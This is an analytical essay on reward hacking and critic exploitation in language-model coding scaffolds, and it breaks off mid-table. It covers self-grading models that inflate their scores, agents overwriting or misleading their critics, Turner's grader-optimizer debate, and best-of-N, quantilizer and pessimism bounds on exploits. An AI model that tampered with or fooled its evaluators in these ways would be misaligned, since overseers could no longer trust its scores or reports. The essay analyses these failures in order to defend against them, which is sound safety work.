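A lemma in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives a lower bound on the advantage of manipulating the reward measurement over acting honestly. Suppose that manipulation is possible in every state and always yields a reward of 1, while honest actions yield at most r on average. Then manipulating now is better than any honest action by at least 1 − r, however heavily the agent discounts the future. This result relies mainly on manipulation always being possible, which would not be the case in a scaffold with good access controls.

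In the paper's experiments, two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on short tasks and graded their own answers. One setup deliberately let the models corrupt their reward by using the grade as the reward. Their grades for their summaries ended up about 0.92 above measured accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grade had no effect on the reward, the gap was still about 0.55. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, but linking the grade to the reward made it worse.

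Even a critic that forecasts its own score will favour tampering only if it predicts that the tampering would work. Ordinary runs probably include few successful attacks on a critic, so a value model trained on them might well give patch B a low score. A prompted judge could infer the patch's effect from the code. The incentive also depends on what the critic forecasts. The OpenHands critic learned to predict whether unit tests would pass, so rewriting the tests might raise its forecast for a patch, but rewriting the critic wouldn't.

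Letting the agent edit the critic's files can also remove the protection. In the formal analysis, Θ_k is safe because it comes before the action it scores. Coding scaffolds often reverse this order. The agent makes 16 full attempts, executing commands as it goes, and the critic scores the results afterwards. If an attempt can write to the critic's files, the critic that scores it may no longer be the one the developers installed. An attempt that changes the critic to give its own patch 1.0 will probably win, even though no part of the system planned this or predicted anything.

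The kind of edit that wins depends on whether the attempts share a critic. If all 16 share one, making it output 1.0 for everything only produces a 16-way tie, but if each attempt has its own copy, the same edit to one copy beats the 15 scores from unedited critics.

The scaffold in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) ranks candidate actions before the agent executes them, which restores the order that the proof relies on. An edit to the critic therefore can't improve its own score, though it can still affect the scores of later steps. For example, in a beam search that keeps eight paths, a step that overwrites the critic might rank eighth and survive. The corrupted critic could then score that path's continuations highest, so that they fill all eight places. The simplest protection is to run the critic as a separate process, started before the attempts, with files that the agent has no permission to change.

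Retraining the critic on the agent's logs creates a subtler problem. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) write a learned reward model's output at step i as M(S_i | D_1, …, D_{i−1}), where D_1, …, D_{i−1} are the feedback the model has learned from so far. People give that feedback on the agent's past behavior, so the agent's actions influence its later rewards through the training data.

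A scaffold that picks one patch using the current critic has no incentive to corrupt the next critic, which plays no part in the choice. The incentive returns when something selects for scores over a longer period, such as a search that looks past the next retraining or a training process that updates the proposer on scores from many rounds. Even without this incentive, the critic can drift. If it slightly overrates patches with confident comments, the scaffold will submit more of them. If the logs then count submitted patches as successes, the next critic will overrate them more.

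One remedy that Everitt and colleagues discuss is to use the reward function that *would have* resulted if a fixed, safe policy had been acting all along. Developers could approximate this by retraining the critic only on the runs of an unchanging reference agent. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a system called WebRL that instead trains its reward model on runs from the current policy. This reduces the mismatch between the behavior the reward model was trained on and the behavior it now scores, which a policy can exploit. A developer who follows WebRL to reduce scoring errors therefore also gives the agent more influence over its critic. Labels from an independent source, such as tests the agent can't modify, would make this much less of a problem.

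### Critics that rely on the agent's account

Planning with the current reward function doesn't prevent reward-input tampering, because an unchanged function can still receive false information. The 2016 paper acknowledges that even if the chess program has no incentive to rewrite its utility function, it might still modify the chessboard program so that it seems to be winning.

Everitt and colleagues also give a version of the gridworld for this problem. The agent sees only four tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its current view of the goal area. It can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, which is like taping a small picture to a camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to cover all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal.

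Sharing its observations with the reward function can deter such an agent from faking diamonds, because the fakes also hide the real world from the agent, which may need that information to earn further reward. Scaffolds often lack this deterrent. The judge used by Raghavendra and colleagues receives only the issue, the checklist and the final patch, while the agent can inspect all of the code. A misleading comment in the patch would distort the judge's information but not the agent's.

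One remedy in the paper is to make the reward depend on the full history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids the problem, because it can withhold reward from any agent that departs from that policy. In the gridworld, it could give reward only for moving one step up, one step right and then standing still. The paper acknowledges that this isn't practical, because anyone who could write such a function could usually program the solution directly.

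Many critics for coding agents read the history of the run, though they have to learn which features of it matter. The critic in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) takes the issue, the history and the current code changes, and estimates the probability that the agent has solved the problem. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured how much the history helps. When their critic picked from 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, the selected attempt solved 42.8% of the problems with the history and 37.6% with the patch alone.

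The record of a run mixes the real output of commands with the model's own commentary. Jain and colleagues found that when their critic wrongly accepted a patch for the mathematics library SymPy, it gave the most attention to the agent's statements that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked. Attention is weak evidence of what caused the verdict, but *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested the effect of commentary more cleanly by rewriting only the reasoning in recorded runs of web agents and leaving every action and screenshot the same. This raised some judges' false positive rates by up to 90%.

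The more ambitious remedy is to reward the agent according to its own beliefs about the world. To predict what it will see once the fake diamonds come off, the agent's world model has to keep track of the real ones. A reward function that uses this estimate instead of the camera image can reward the agent for real diamonds, but only if it interprets the estimate correctly. If the model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1) and an update reverses the order of the numbers, the reward function would encourage the wrong behavior. Claim 9 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its world model, provided that the model is private and the reward function is fixed. Claim 8 is that a TI-considering agent may try to keep the model as it is.

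The verifier for coding agents in *LatentSift* is somewhat similar. It computes its scores from the policy's cached internal states, although it does so to save tokens, not to prevent tampering. It probably doesn't offer the same protection, because a language model's internal states may not contain a sound estimate of whether a patch works. If the model is wrong about its patch, its internal states may reflect the same error.

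Checking the world directly is more straightforward. Sun and colleagues distinguish between evidence from the "record", which shows only what the agent's tool calls returned, and evidence about the "world", which comes from inspecting or running what the agent delivered. Their verifier does not pass a result on the record alone. They tested it on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, each with five attempts, some successful and some not. It picked a successful attempt on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a method that used the same language model to score the recorded runs.

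But the agent itself produces some of the evidence that a verifier finds in the world. In two of the six failures, the verifier approved a bad attempt because its checks relied on the state the agent had left the system in. Generating the evidence independently would be safer. ProRe, another system in the survey of interface agents, sends its own probes into the live environment. Jain and colleagues trained a separate agent to write tests for the patches. Choosing patches by these tests alone solved 43.7% of the problems, about as many as choosing by the critic alone, but using both solved 51.0%.

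Protecting the critic's files and checking its inputs doesn't solve the third problem, which is that an intact evaluator can misjudge accurate information. A critic can read every line of a patch, with no misleading comments, and still miss the leap-year bug. Tests also miss errors. On most of the problems that Jain and colleagues examined, fewer than 20% of the generated tests could distinguish the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. Drawing more candidates can make matters worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that under best-of-N with an imperfect reward model, true quality typically rises at first and then declines as N grows.

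The diagrams don't help much with this either because, as Everitt and colleagues noted in 2019, inputs that fool an imperfect system don't show up prominently in an analysis of a rational agent's incentives. People disagree about whether anything in a scaffold would search for patches that fool the critic. Turner argues that only an agent that aims at the evaluation itself has a reason to.

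## Whether a system that contains a critic is trying to please it

Turner set out this view in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker. The essays criticize a design found in several proposals for safe AI, in which an *actor* comes up with plans and a *grader* evaluates them. In a scaffold, the proposer does the actor's job and the critic does the grader's. But Turner's actor also aims to get high grades, and it isn't obvious that anything in a scaffold does. Turner calls an agent with this aim a *grader-optimizer*.

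### The case against aiming at grades

Suppose designers want an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would yield, and they train the actor to want high estimates. Turner's argument that this will fail has three steps:

1. An actor that aims at a high grade looks for the plan with the highest grade, even if it is a bad plan that the grader overrates.
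2. Every realistic grader badly overrates some plans, and a capable actor with enough plans to choose from can find them.
3. The designers therefore have to defend the grader against an actor that they built to beat it.

The first step is true almost by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the second. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Ten options at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ plans, and a single badly overrated one can cause trouble. Turner thinks simple goals such as petting dogs or planting flowers have the same problem, because the actor has to fool only the grader. In 2022 Turner was about 95% confident that people wouldn't train a grader that is secure against the actor it grades, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

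Turner argues that checking a plan stops being easier than making one when the planner knows how the checking works and designs the plan to defeat it.

Some graders cannot be fooled, such as one that gives 1 to a single listed plan and 0 to everything else. Turner accepts this, but points out that the designers would already have to know the right plan. A critic that accepted only one known patch would be just as reliable, but nobody would need an agent to find that patch.

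Turner supports the third step with the principle that people shouldn't build a computation that is trying to hurt them. Even if the grader were never fooled, the system would waste effort because one part would be working against another, like a toaster with a refrigerator inside.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about the thing being evaluated. In a thought experiment, a mother whose son has been goofing off at school can choose what he will care about. *Value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well, while *evaluation-child* cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.

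At first the two children act alike. Evaluation-child predicts how his mother would rate each plan, and the top-rated plans involve studying. But she has a crush on the gym teacher, so his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve time near the gym. As he gets smarter, he studies less and spends more time there. Eventually he works out her whole evaluation procedure and finds that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of her returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. An equally smart value-child has no reason to write the scribbles, because they don't involve any hard work.

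Value-child still makes plans. If his friends are talking about a video game before class, he might predict that the conversation will distract him later and walk away. He also makes mistakes. In an example a correspondent sent to Turner, he reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agrees that this could happen, but value-child would want to avoid such errors, while evaluation-child looks for them.

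Some readers thought Turner was condemning every system that contains a grader. In December 2022 Turner added a note that "grader-optimizer" covers only cases where the actor is mainly or only optimizing the grader's output. Someone whose only goal in life is to carry out the plan they would rate as most fun is a grader-optimizer, but someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not. Using a grader to give rewards during training doesn't count either, because the trained agent may not aim at the grades.

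Grader-optimization also doesn't require physical tampering. An agent could optimize for how highly Albert Einstein would rate its plans, even though nobody can interfere with Einstein's brain today. Planning with the current reward function, the remedy for reward-function tampering, therefore doesn't prevent grader-optimization. Evaluation-child already judges every plan with his current model of his mother, and he exploits the model's mistakes without altering it.

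### How a scaffold selects errors that no part of it seeks

By this definition, the agent with 16 patches is often not a grader-optimizer. The proposer wrote the patches in response to a bug report and may have no information about the critic. The critic only outputs numbers, and the loop that compares them has no beliefs or goals, so no part of the system is trying to fool another part.

The scaffold still tends to submit patches that the critic overrates. Suppose one of the 16 patches fails in leap years because the proposer learned a common shortcut for handling dates. That habit explains why the patch was proposed, but if it then beats a sound patch, it may do so because the critic failed to detect the shortcut.

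Smith and Winkler (2006) analyzed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for people who rank options by estimated value. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment rises to 1.77 with 16 such options and 3.24 with 1,000.

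Patches usually differ in quality, so selection does some good as well. Suppose their true quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the critic's errors also have a standard deviation of 10. If both follow independent normal distributions, the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, and the top score among 16 patches averages

50 + 1.77 × 14.1 ≈ 75.

Half the variance in the scores comes from error, so on average half of the winning patch's 25-point lead over the mean is error too. Its expected quality is 62.5, which is well below its score of 75 but much better than the 50 expected from a random patch.

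The curse weakens as the gap between the candidates' true values grows. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to some of their simulation results still shows this decline in expected disappointment. If one patch fixes the bug and the other 15 crash the program, the critic would have to make a very large error to pick a wrong one.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that they describe as disciplined skepticism. In the patch example, it pulls each score toward the average quality μ:

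corrected score = μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (score − μ),

where τ is the standard deviation of true quality and σ that of the critic's error. The winner's 75 becomes 62.5, and the expected disappointment disappears.

But when σ is the same for every patch, this correction doesn't change their order, so the scaffold still submits the same patch. The correction affects the choice only if the critic is less reliable about some patches than others. Suppose a strange-looking patch scores 90, but the critic's error for patches of that kind has a standard deviation of 30. Its corrected score is 54, so it loses to the ordinary patch with 62.5.

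Turner doubts that the remedy would work under a very wide search. The estimates of μ, τ and σ can also be wrong, and a search over enough plans will find the ones for which those errors matter most.

### Which of Turner's conclusions need a motive

A system has a *motive* to fool its grader if it produces plans because they will get high grades. *Selection* requires only that a plan is generated and that the plan with the highest grade is chosen. A commenter on the second essay made a similar distinction, saying it is nearly a tautology that people do what feels like a good idea to them, but only hedonists think about how to produce that feeling and do whatever leads to it. Turner replied that they didn't seem to disagree. Best-of-N resembles people doing what feels like a good idea, because it acts on high scores without any part of it having to think about scores.

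Several of Turner's conclusions hold for selection alone, while others depend on a motive:

| Conclusion | Does it need a motive? |
|---|---|
| The chosen plan tends to be worse than its grade suggests | No, picking the highest of several imperfect grades is enough |
| Considering more plans favors larger errors | No |
| The grader has to be reliable on every possible plan | Not if the search is exhaustive, but in a narrow search, yes |
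| The actor studies the grader to find its weaknesses | Yes |
| The actor and the grader work against each other | Yes |

A proposer's motive can make a large difference in a small search. Suppose one in 1,000 of an ordinary proposer's patches is bad but would get the top score. The chance that a set of 16 includes at least one such patch is about 1.6%. If the proposer is trying to fool the critic and succeeds with half its patches, the chance is above 99.99%. A model might acquire such a motive from training on a critic's scores, for example.

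The scaffold's code would look the same in both cases. This problem came up when Turner wrote a short program for an agent that values diamonds. The program samples five changes to its current plan and adopts the first one it predicts will yield more diamonds. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that this looks like an agent that optimizes the output of a diamond-counting grader.

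Turner answered that the part that generates plans and the part that grades them aren't interchangeable modules. An agent trained with rewards for diamonds learns to think of ways to make diamonds, while one trained with rewards for a grader's output might learn to think of ways to study the grader. Turner also admitted being somewhat confused about the exact definition. But if this answer is right, the ranking loop alone isn't enough to tell whether a scaffold is a grader-optimizer, because that depends on what the proposer learned to aim at.

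### When an agent's own values are slightly wrong

Shah's main objection is that value-child has a parallel problem. Training might produce an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work and keeps enrolling in harder courses and getting worse grades. An agent with slightly wrong values can cause harm by pursuing them, without fooling anyone.

Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect. For example, one student may care a bit more about grades and another about learning, but both will probably do well at school. On this view, values guide a search but aren't what it maximizes, so a small flaw in them doesn't draw the search toward it the way a flaw in a grader does.

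Shah worries about a different kind of flaw, in which the trainers' evaluation fails during training instead of during use. Suppose the trainers reward an agent for a picture of diamonds because they mistake it for real diamonds. The agent may come to value such pictures and pursue them as competently as another agent would pursue diamonds.

Charles Foster, another participant, defended Turner by arguing that designers of a grader-optimizer have to give the actor the intended aim and also build a grader that the actor can't exploit, whereas designers of a value-child only have to do the first. Shah accepted that there were two tasks but thought both depended on accurately evaluating what a model is doing. By the end they mostly agreed. Foster still found agents with their own values more promising on balance, but he accepted that this wasn't obvious.

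A scaffold can have both problems. The proposer's habits come from training, which may have rewarded the wrong things, and the critic can rank the results wrongly. These errors could reinforce each other if the evaluator used in training and the critic make the same mistakes. For example, if both overrate patches with confident comments, the proposer will write many such patches and the critic will rank them highly. An independent critic would be more likely to catch errors that training missed.

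### When the search is very wide

Turner notes that people usually consider only a few plans, perhaps three at most, and rarely come across one that badly fools them. Shah thinks a short list provides no safety by itself, because it matters how the agent came up with those plans. The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a further problem. People sometimes invent dangerous ideologies and talk themselves into them, even though each person searches very little. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as that society does, and so run into as many dangerous ideas.

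Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than the essays had assumed, but thought that a reflective agent would steer away from them. Vivek Hebbar, a commenter, described how this could work. An agent that knows its evaluations are fallible can evaluate the plan of searching widely and taking the top-rated result. It would expect that result to be one it had overrated by mistake, so it would give the plan a low rating and search less.

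An ordinary best-of-N loop can't do this, because it generates as many candidates as the developer specified and neither the loop nor the critic assesses whether the search is too wide. The objection is therefore stronger for scaffolds than for value-child. In the earlier example, the chance of including one of the rare critic-fooling patches rises from 1.6% with 16 candidates to 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. With that many candidates, it makes little difference for this kind of patch whether the proposer had a motive to fool the critic.

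A motive would still matter for more elaborate attacks. An ordinary proposer might write a patch tailored to the critic's weaknesses once in a trillion attempts, so even 5,000 candidates would almost never include one. A capable proposer that wanted a high score could write one on purpose.

### When the grader is neither simple nor fixed

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that Turner was really arguing against simple graders that are never updated, can't consider whether a plan seems sketchy, and face an enormous number of possible plans. A grader could instead compare a plan with a billion learned patterns and average the results, and it would work about as well without a few of those patterns. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed the disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that the argument was about actors that aim for high grades.

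Shah also proposed showing the grader the actor's reasoning as well as the finished plan. The grader could also approve plans that improve the grader itself before the actor gets any smarter. Foster pointed out that an actor that wants high grades will choose such a plan only if the grader scores that plan higher than every plan that tricks the grader. Showing the grader the actor's reasoning can also backfire if the reasoning sways the grader.

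*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to make the grader more cautious. It considers best-of-N with a reward model that is accurate only on typical samples from the base policy. The method estimates how uncertain the reward model is about each answer and ranks the answers by

score − λ × uncertainty,

where a larger λ means more caution. With λ = 1, an ordinary patch with a score of 75 and an uncertainty of 10 gets 65. A strange one with a score of 90 and an uncertainty of 30 gets 60, so the ordinary patch wins.

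An actor that aims for a high grade could look for bad plans that seem typical, because the uncertainty estimate now affects the grade. An ordinary proposer doesn't respond to the new critic. As long as nobody trains it on the critic's scores, developers can fix the critic's errors one at a time without the proposer looking for new ones to exploit.

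## How far a narrow search can move an agent from its trained habits

Best-of-N can only submit candidates the proposer wrote. This limits the damage a bad critic can do, even one that always gives the worst candidate its highest score. The limit is easy to derive, and it quantifies the reply that a narrow search keeps an agent close to its habits. The derivation also shows that some kinds of search escape the limit much faster than others.

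### A bound that doesn't depend on the critic

Call a candidate an *exploit* if it gets its score by corrupting or fooling the critic, and let p be the probability that a single sample from the base policy is an exploit. The chance that N independent samples include no exploit is (1 − p)^N, and in that case the scaffold has none to submit. Therefore

P(best-of-N submits an exploit) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

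The formula doesn't include the critic's scores, so it holds for any way of choosing among the N samples. The simpler bound, Np, holds even if the samples aren't independent. It also covers an attempt that overwrites the critic's files while running, because that attempt must be one of the N samples before it can have any effect.

Suppose each action the proposer samples has a probability p of 0.000001 of being an exploit, and the critic chooses from N = 16 samples. The chance of submitting an exploit is then at most 0.000016 per decision, or 1.6% over 1,000 decisions. Without a critic, the same proposer would have a 0.1% chance over 1,000 decisions, so even the worst possible critic raises the risk by a factor of at most 16.

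The weak point of this calculation is p, which has to include every kind of exploit and is hard to measure. A thousand different exploits, each with a probability of one in a million, bring p to 0.1%. A developer who reads 1,000 samples and finds no exploits can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.3%, which puts the bound for best-of-16 at 4.7% per decision. Confirming that p is below one in a million this way would take about three million samples.

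The value of p also has to hold in every situation the search reaches, not just on average at the start of a task. Suppose that in one of the 1,000 decisions, the agent has just opened the script that computes its score, and exploits make up 1% of what the proposer writes next. That decision raises the bound for the whole series from 1.6% to about 16%.

### How much the ranking changes each candidate's chances

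The bound describes the worst case. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of every output. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-N returns output y with probability

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

where F(y) is the chance that one sample from the base policy scores at most as high as y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower. For a rare output whose score beats a fraction u of all samples, this multiplies the original probability by about N × u^(N−1). With N = 16, the factors are:

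| Share of samples that the output beats | Best-of-16 multiplies its probability by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0005 |
| 83% | 1 |
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 13.8 |
| All of them | 16 |

Best-of-16 sampling makes an exploit 16 times as likely only if the critic scores it above almost everything else. If the critic gives it a middling score, best-of-16 almost eliminates it. A critic can therefore provide some protection without identifying an exploit as an attack, as long as it doesn't give the exploit a high score.

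Researchers often summarize the effect of a search in one number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy. This is the average, over the outputs of the search, of the logarithm of how much likelier the search made each one. For best-of-N it satisfies

KL divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Many papers had treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the critic scores 1 higher. However large N is, the most the search can do is always return 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

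A small divergence is a much weaker guarantee against exploits than the Np bound. The divergence is an average, so a policy could keep it at 1.84 and still produce exploits about 16% of the time when the base policy produces them once in a million. Best-of-16 can't do this because it caps how much more likely each output can become. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives a bound that includes this cap. The bound covers the Rényi divergences, a family that can give more weight to the largest changes. As that weight increases, the bound approaches log N, which means that no output becomes more than N times as likely. Training with a KL penalty, a common way to keep a model near its starting point, provides no such cap.

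### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision rule with this kind of cap in 2015, before anyone built language-model agents. Her *quantilizer* ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), gives the main result. A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

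Picking from the top tenth of the critic's ranking makes each action there 10 times as likely as before and rules out the rest. If costs can't be negative, the expected cost therefore grows by at most a factor of 10, even if all the costly actions are in the top tenth. For best-of-N, the factor is at most N. If the base policy's exploits cost its owner $1,000 a year on average, then under best-of-16 they cost at most $16,000 a year on average, however the critic ranks the actions.

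Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy for a given cap. Best-of-16 and a quantilizer with q = 1/16 share a cap of 16, but by the critic's scores, the quantilizer's output beats 96.9% of the base policy's samples on average, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. A scaffold can quantilize by setting a score threshold and sampling until a candidate passes, a procedure Beirami and colleagues call "rewind-and-repeat". It needs 16 samples on average if one candidate in 16 passes. They find that best-of-N gets more reward for a given KL divergence, while rewind-and-repeat gets more for a given amount of computation. Which is safer depends on whether average drift or the cap on each output matters more, and the cap matters more for rare and very harmful exploits.

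According to MIRI, quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution, and they do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. Scaffolds share at least the first weakness, since their base distribution is whatever the language model learned to write. Repetition is a problem for them too, because the factors by which each search multiplies an action's probability can compound.

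### Why depth weakens the protection faster than width

Suppose an exploit takes three steps: the agent must find the script that scores its work, learn what the script checks for, and write a patch that triggers that check. If the base policy takes each step with probability 0.01, it completes the exploit once in a million runs on average.

A best-of-16 scaffold that ranks only finished runs submits the exploit with probability at most 0.0016%. Now suppose the scaffold samples 16 candidates for each step, keeps the best and continues from there. The chance that a set of 16 contains the next step of the exploit is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 14.9%. If the critic ranks that step first whenever it appears, the chance of completing all three is

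0.149³ ≈ 0.0033, or about 0.3%.

Both scaffolds generate 48 steps, but the second is about 200 times as likely to end in the exploit. A scaffold that ranks finished runs would need about 3,300 of them to have the same chance.

Ranking N finished runs multiplies the probability of any whole sequence by at most N, while ranking N candidates at every step can multiply it by up to N each time, or N^d over d steps. With N = 16, that cap is 4,096 for three steps and about a trillion for ten. The cap grows exponentially with the number of steps ranked, but only polynomially with the width of the search, N.

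Elaborate exploits are normally unlikely because many steps have to happen in a row. Adding a fourth step with a probability of 0.01 makes an exploit 100 times less likely when the scaffold ranks finished runs, but only about seven times less likely when it ranks every step. Ranking every step therefore removes most of the protection that an exploit's complexity provides.

In beam search, the cap after the first step depends on how many continuations each kept path gets. With 64 candidates per step and eight kept paths, each path gets eight continuations, so the cap for a three-step exploit is 64 × 8 × 8, again 4,096, but each further step multiplies it by eight rather than 16. A first step with a mediocre score is more likely to survive in beam search, because it only has to rank in the top eight.

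Beirami and colleagues proved a similar result for the divergence. If a scaffold ranks blocks of text one after another, with N candidates each time, its divergence is at most the average number of rankings times (log N − (N − 1)/N). Three rankings of 16 candidates allow a divergence of up to 5.5, while best-of-N on finished runs would need an N of about 670 to reach that. They also report that ranking blocks generally achieves similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with an N ten times smaller. Ranking blocks gets to high-scoring outputs quickly, which is why developers use it and also why it is risky.

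All this assumes that the critic favors the exploit at every step. If the first step scores in the middle of the 16 candidates, the search will nearly always drop it, and the exploit will end there. Experiments with step-level search could test whether real critics favor the early steps of an exploit.

### When more candidates make the result worse

A wider search selects for the critic's ordinary mistakes as well as rare exploits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) describes how true quality rises and then falls as a result.

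A simple model shows how the fall comes about. Suppose a critic ranks patches perfectly, except that the 1% with the highest scores are worthless. Let the quality of every other patch be the fraction of samples it beats. The expected quality of the patch that best-of-N submits is then

N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1).

Patch quality is 0.49 for a single sample, 0.81 for N = 10, 0.79 for N = 16 and 0.36 for N = 100. A developer who went from 10 candidates to 100 would get worse patches than one who never used a critic. In general, if the critic overrates a fraction p of patches in this way, quality peaks near N = 1/√p. If p is one in a million, the peak is near N = 1,000, so a search of ordinary size would not reach it.

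Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze the problem in general in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They measure the critic's error by ε², its mean squared error on samples from the base policy. They measure *coverage* by C, which is how many times more likely an ideal policy is to produce good answers than the base policy. If the base policy solves a task once in 16 attempts, and the ideal policy keeps only those solutions, then C is 16.

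The first result is that every method that samples from the base policy and scores the samples with the critic falls short of the ideal policy by at least ¼ × √C × ε on some problems. With C = 16 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation doesn't help, because the critic doesn't contain the missing information.

For best-of-N, they prove that the shortfall is at most on the order of

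C × log(1/ε) / N + √N × ε.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because, as in the Np bound, selection can make an answer at most N times as likely. The critic's mean squared error on the answers it selects is therefore at most N × ε². If ε is 0.05, the second term is 0.2 at N = 16 and reaches 1 at N = 400, where the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-N does this badly, though an actual critic may be much better than the worst case.

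Increasing the number of candidates, N, helps the search find good answers but also moves it away from the region near the base policy, where the critic is reliable. Even with the ideal N, the guarantee for best-of-N scales with ε^(2/3), while the best possible guarantee scales with ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring other factors.

### Pessimism and hedging

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to separate the two jobs. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, takes the base policy's probability for an answer with score r and multiplies it by

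max(0, (r − λ)/β).

The developer chooses β, and the algorithm computes λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base policy writes four patches equally often and the critic scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.2, the algorithm returns them with probabilities of about 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With β = 0.05 it always returns the top patch, and with β = 1 it picks much more evenly. β now limits how many times more likely any answer can become, so a larger N only makes the sampling more accurate. The paper proves that this method achieves the best possible rate and that its guarantee doesn't get worse as N increases.

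In one set of experiments, Huang and colleagues used the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, with four reward models as critics. These are the changes in accuracy compared with a single sample:

| Critic (number of parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
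| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the two larger critics, best-of-N still did well at more than 8,000 candidates, so a wide search isn't always harmful. The comparison somewhat favors the pessimistic method, which was given the best β for each case, while best-of-N had a fixed and very large N. Many of the differences across the tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks have only right and wrong answers, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal for such tasks.

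*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses simple sampling and tries to find the right number of samples. In the paper, Hadi Khalaf and colleagues compare the problem to the *winner's curse* in auctions, a relative of the optimizer's curse in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. They argue that as the number of samples, N, grows, true quality changes direction at most once, so it may rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or move steadily in either direction.

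The chance of submitting a good patch doesn't always rise to a single peak and then fall as the number of samples, N, grows. For example, the patches a critic ranks in the bottom third and those it ranks between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles might be worthless, while all the others are good. The chance that the top-ranked patch is good would then be 66% for one sample, 91% for N = 10, 10% for N = 1,000 and nearly 100% for N = 100,000. A single peak is still a reasonable guess for a critic that goes wrong mainly at the very top of its range.

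If there is a single peak, a developer can look for it with the paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, which uses outputs that have both critic scores and true quality scores to compute where quality stops rising. It can tune N directly or tune a softer rule that picks candidate i with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 10, a patch with a score of 0.9 is chosen over one with 0.8 only 73% of the time. A third option, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of candidates at random. When scores are uniformly distributed, it comes very close to the best possible trade-off between the critic's score and KL divergence.

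Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, using a critic that they deliberately made misjudge its top-scoring responses. Even when the errors affected only the top 5%, the tuned soft rule achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with around 50 or more candidates. In a second experiment, they trained small critics on the preferences of a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. Some of these critics were so poor that the best setting was to ignore them.

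The true scores are hard to get. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a more expensive judge, but that judge also makes errors, and HedgeTune would use its scores as if they were true. The N that is best on average can also be wrong for a particular task. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins for each prompt.

The uncertainty penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution* doesn't need this calibration. To estimate the uncertainty, Yu, Wu and Block trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network does this badly for unusual answers, so its error serves as the penalty. They trained it only on GSM8K and tested it with up to 512 candidates from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the peak accuracy for any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

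| Benchmark | Critic alone | Critic with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
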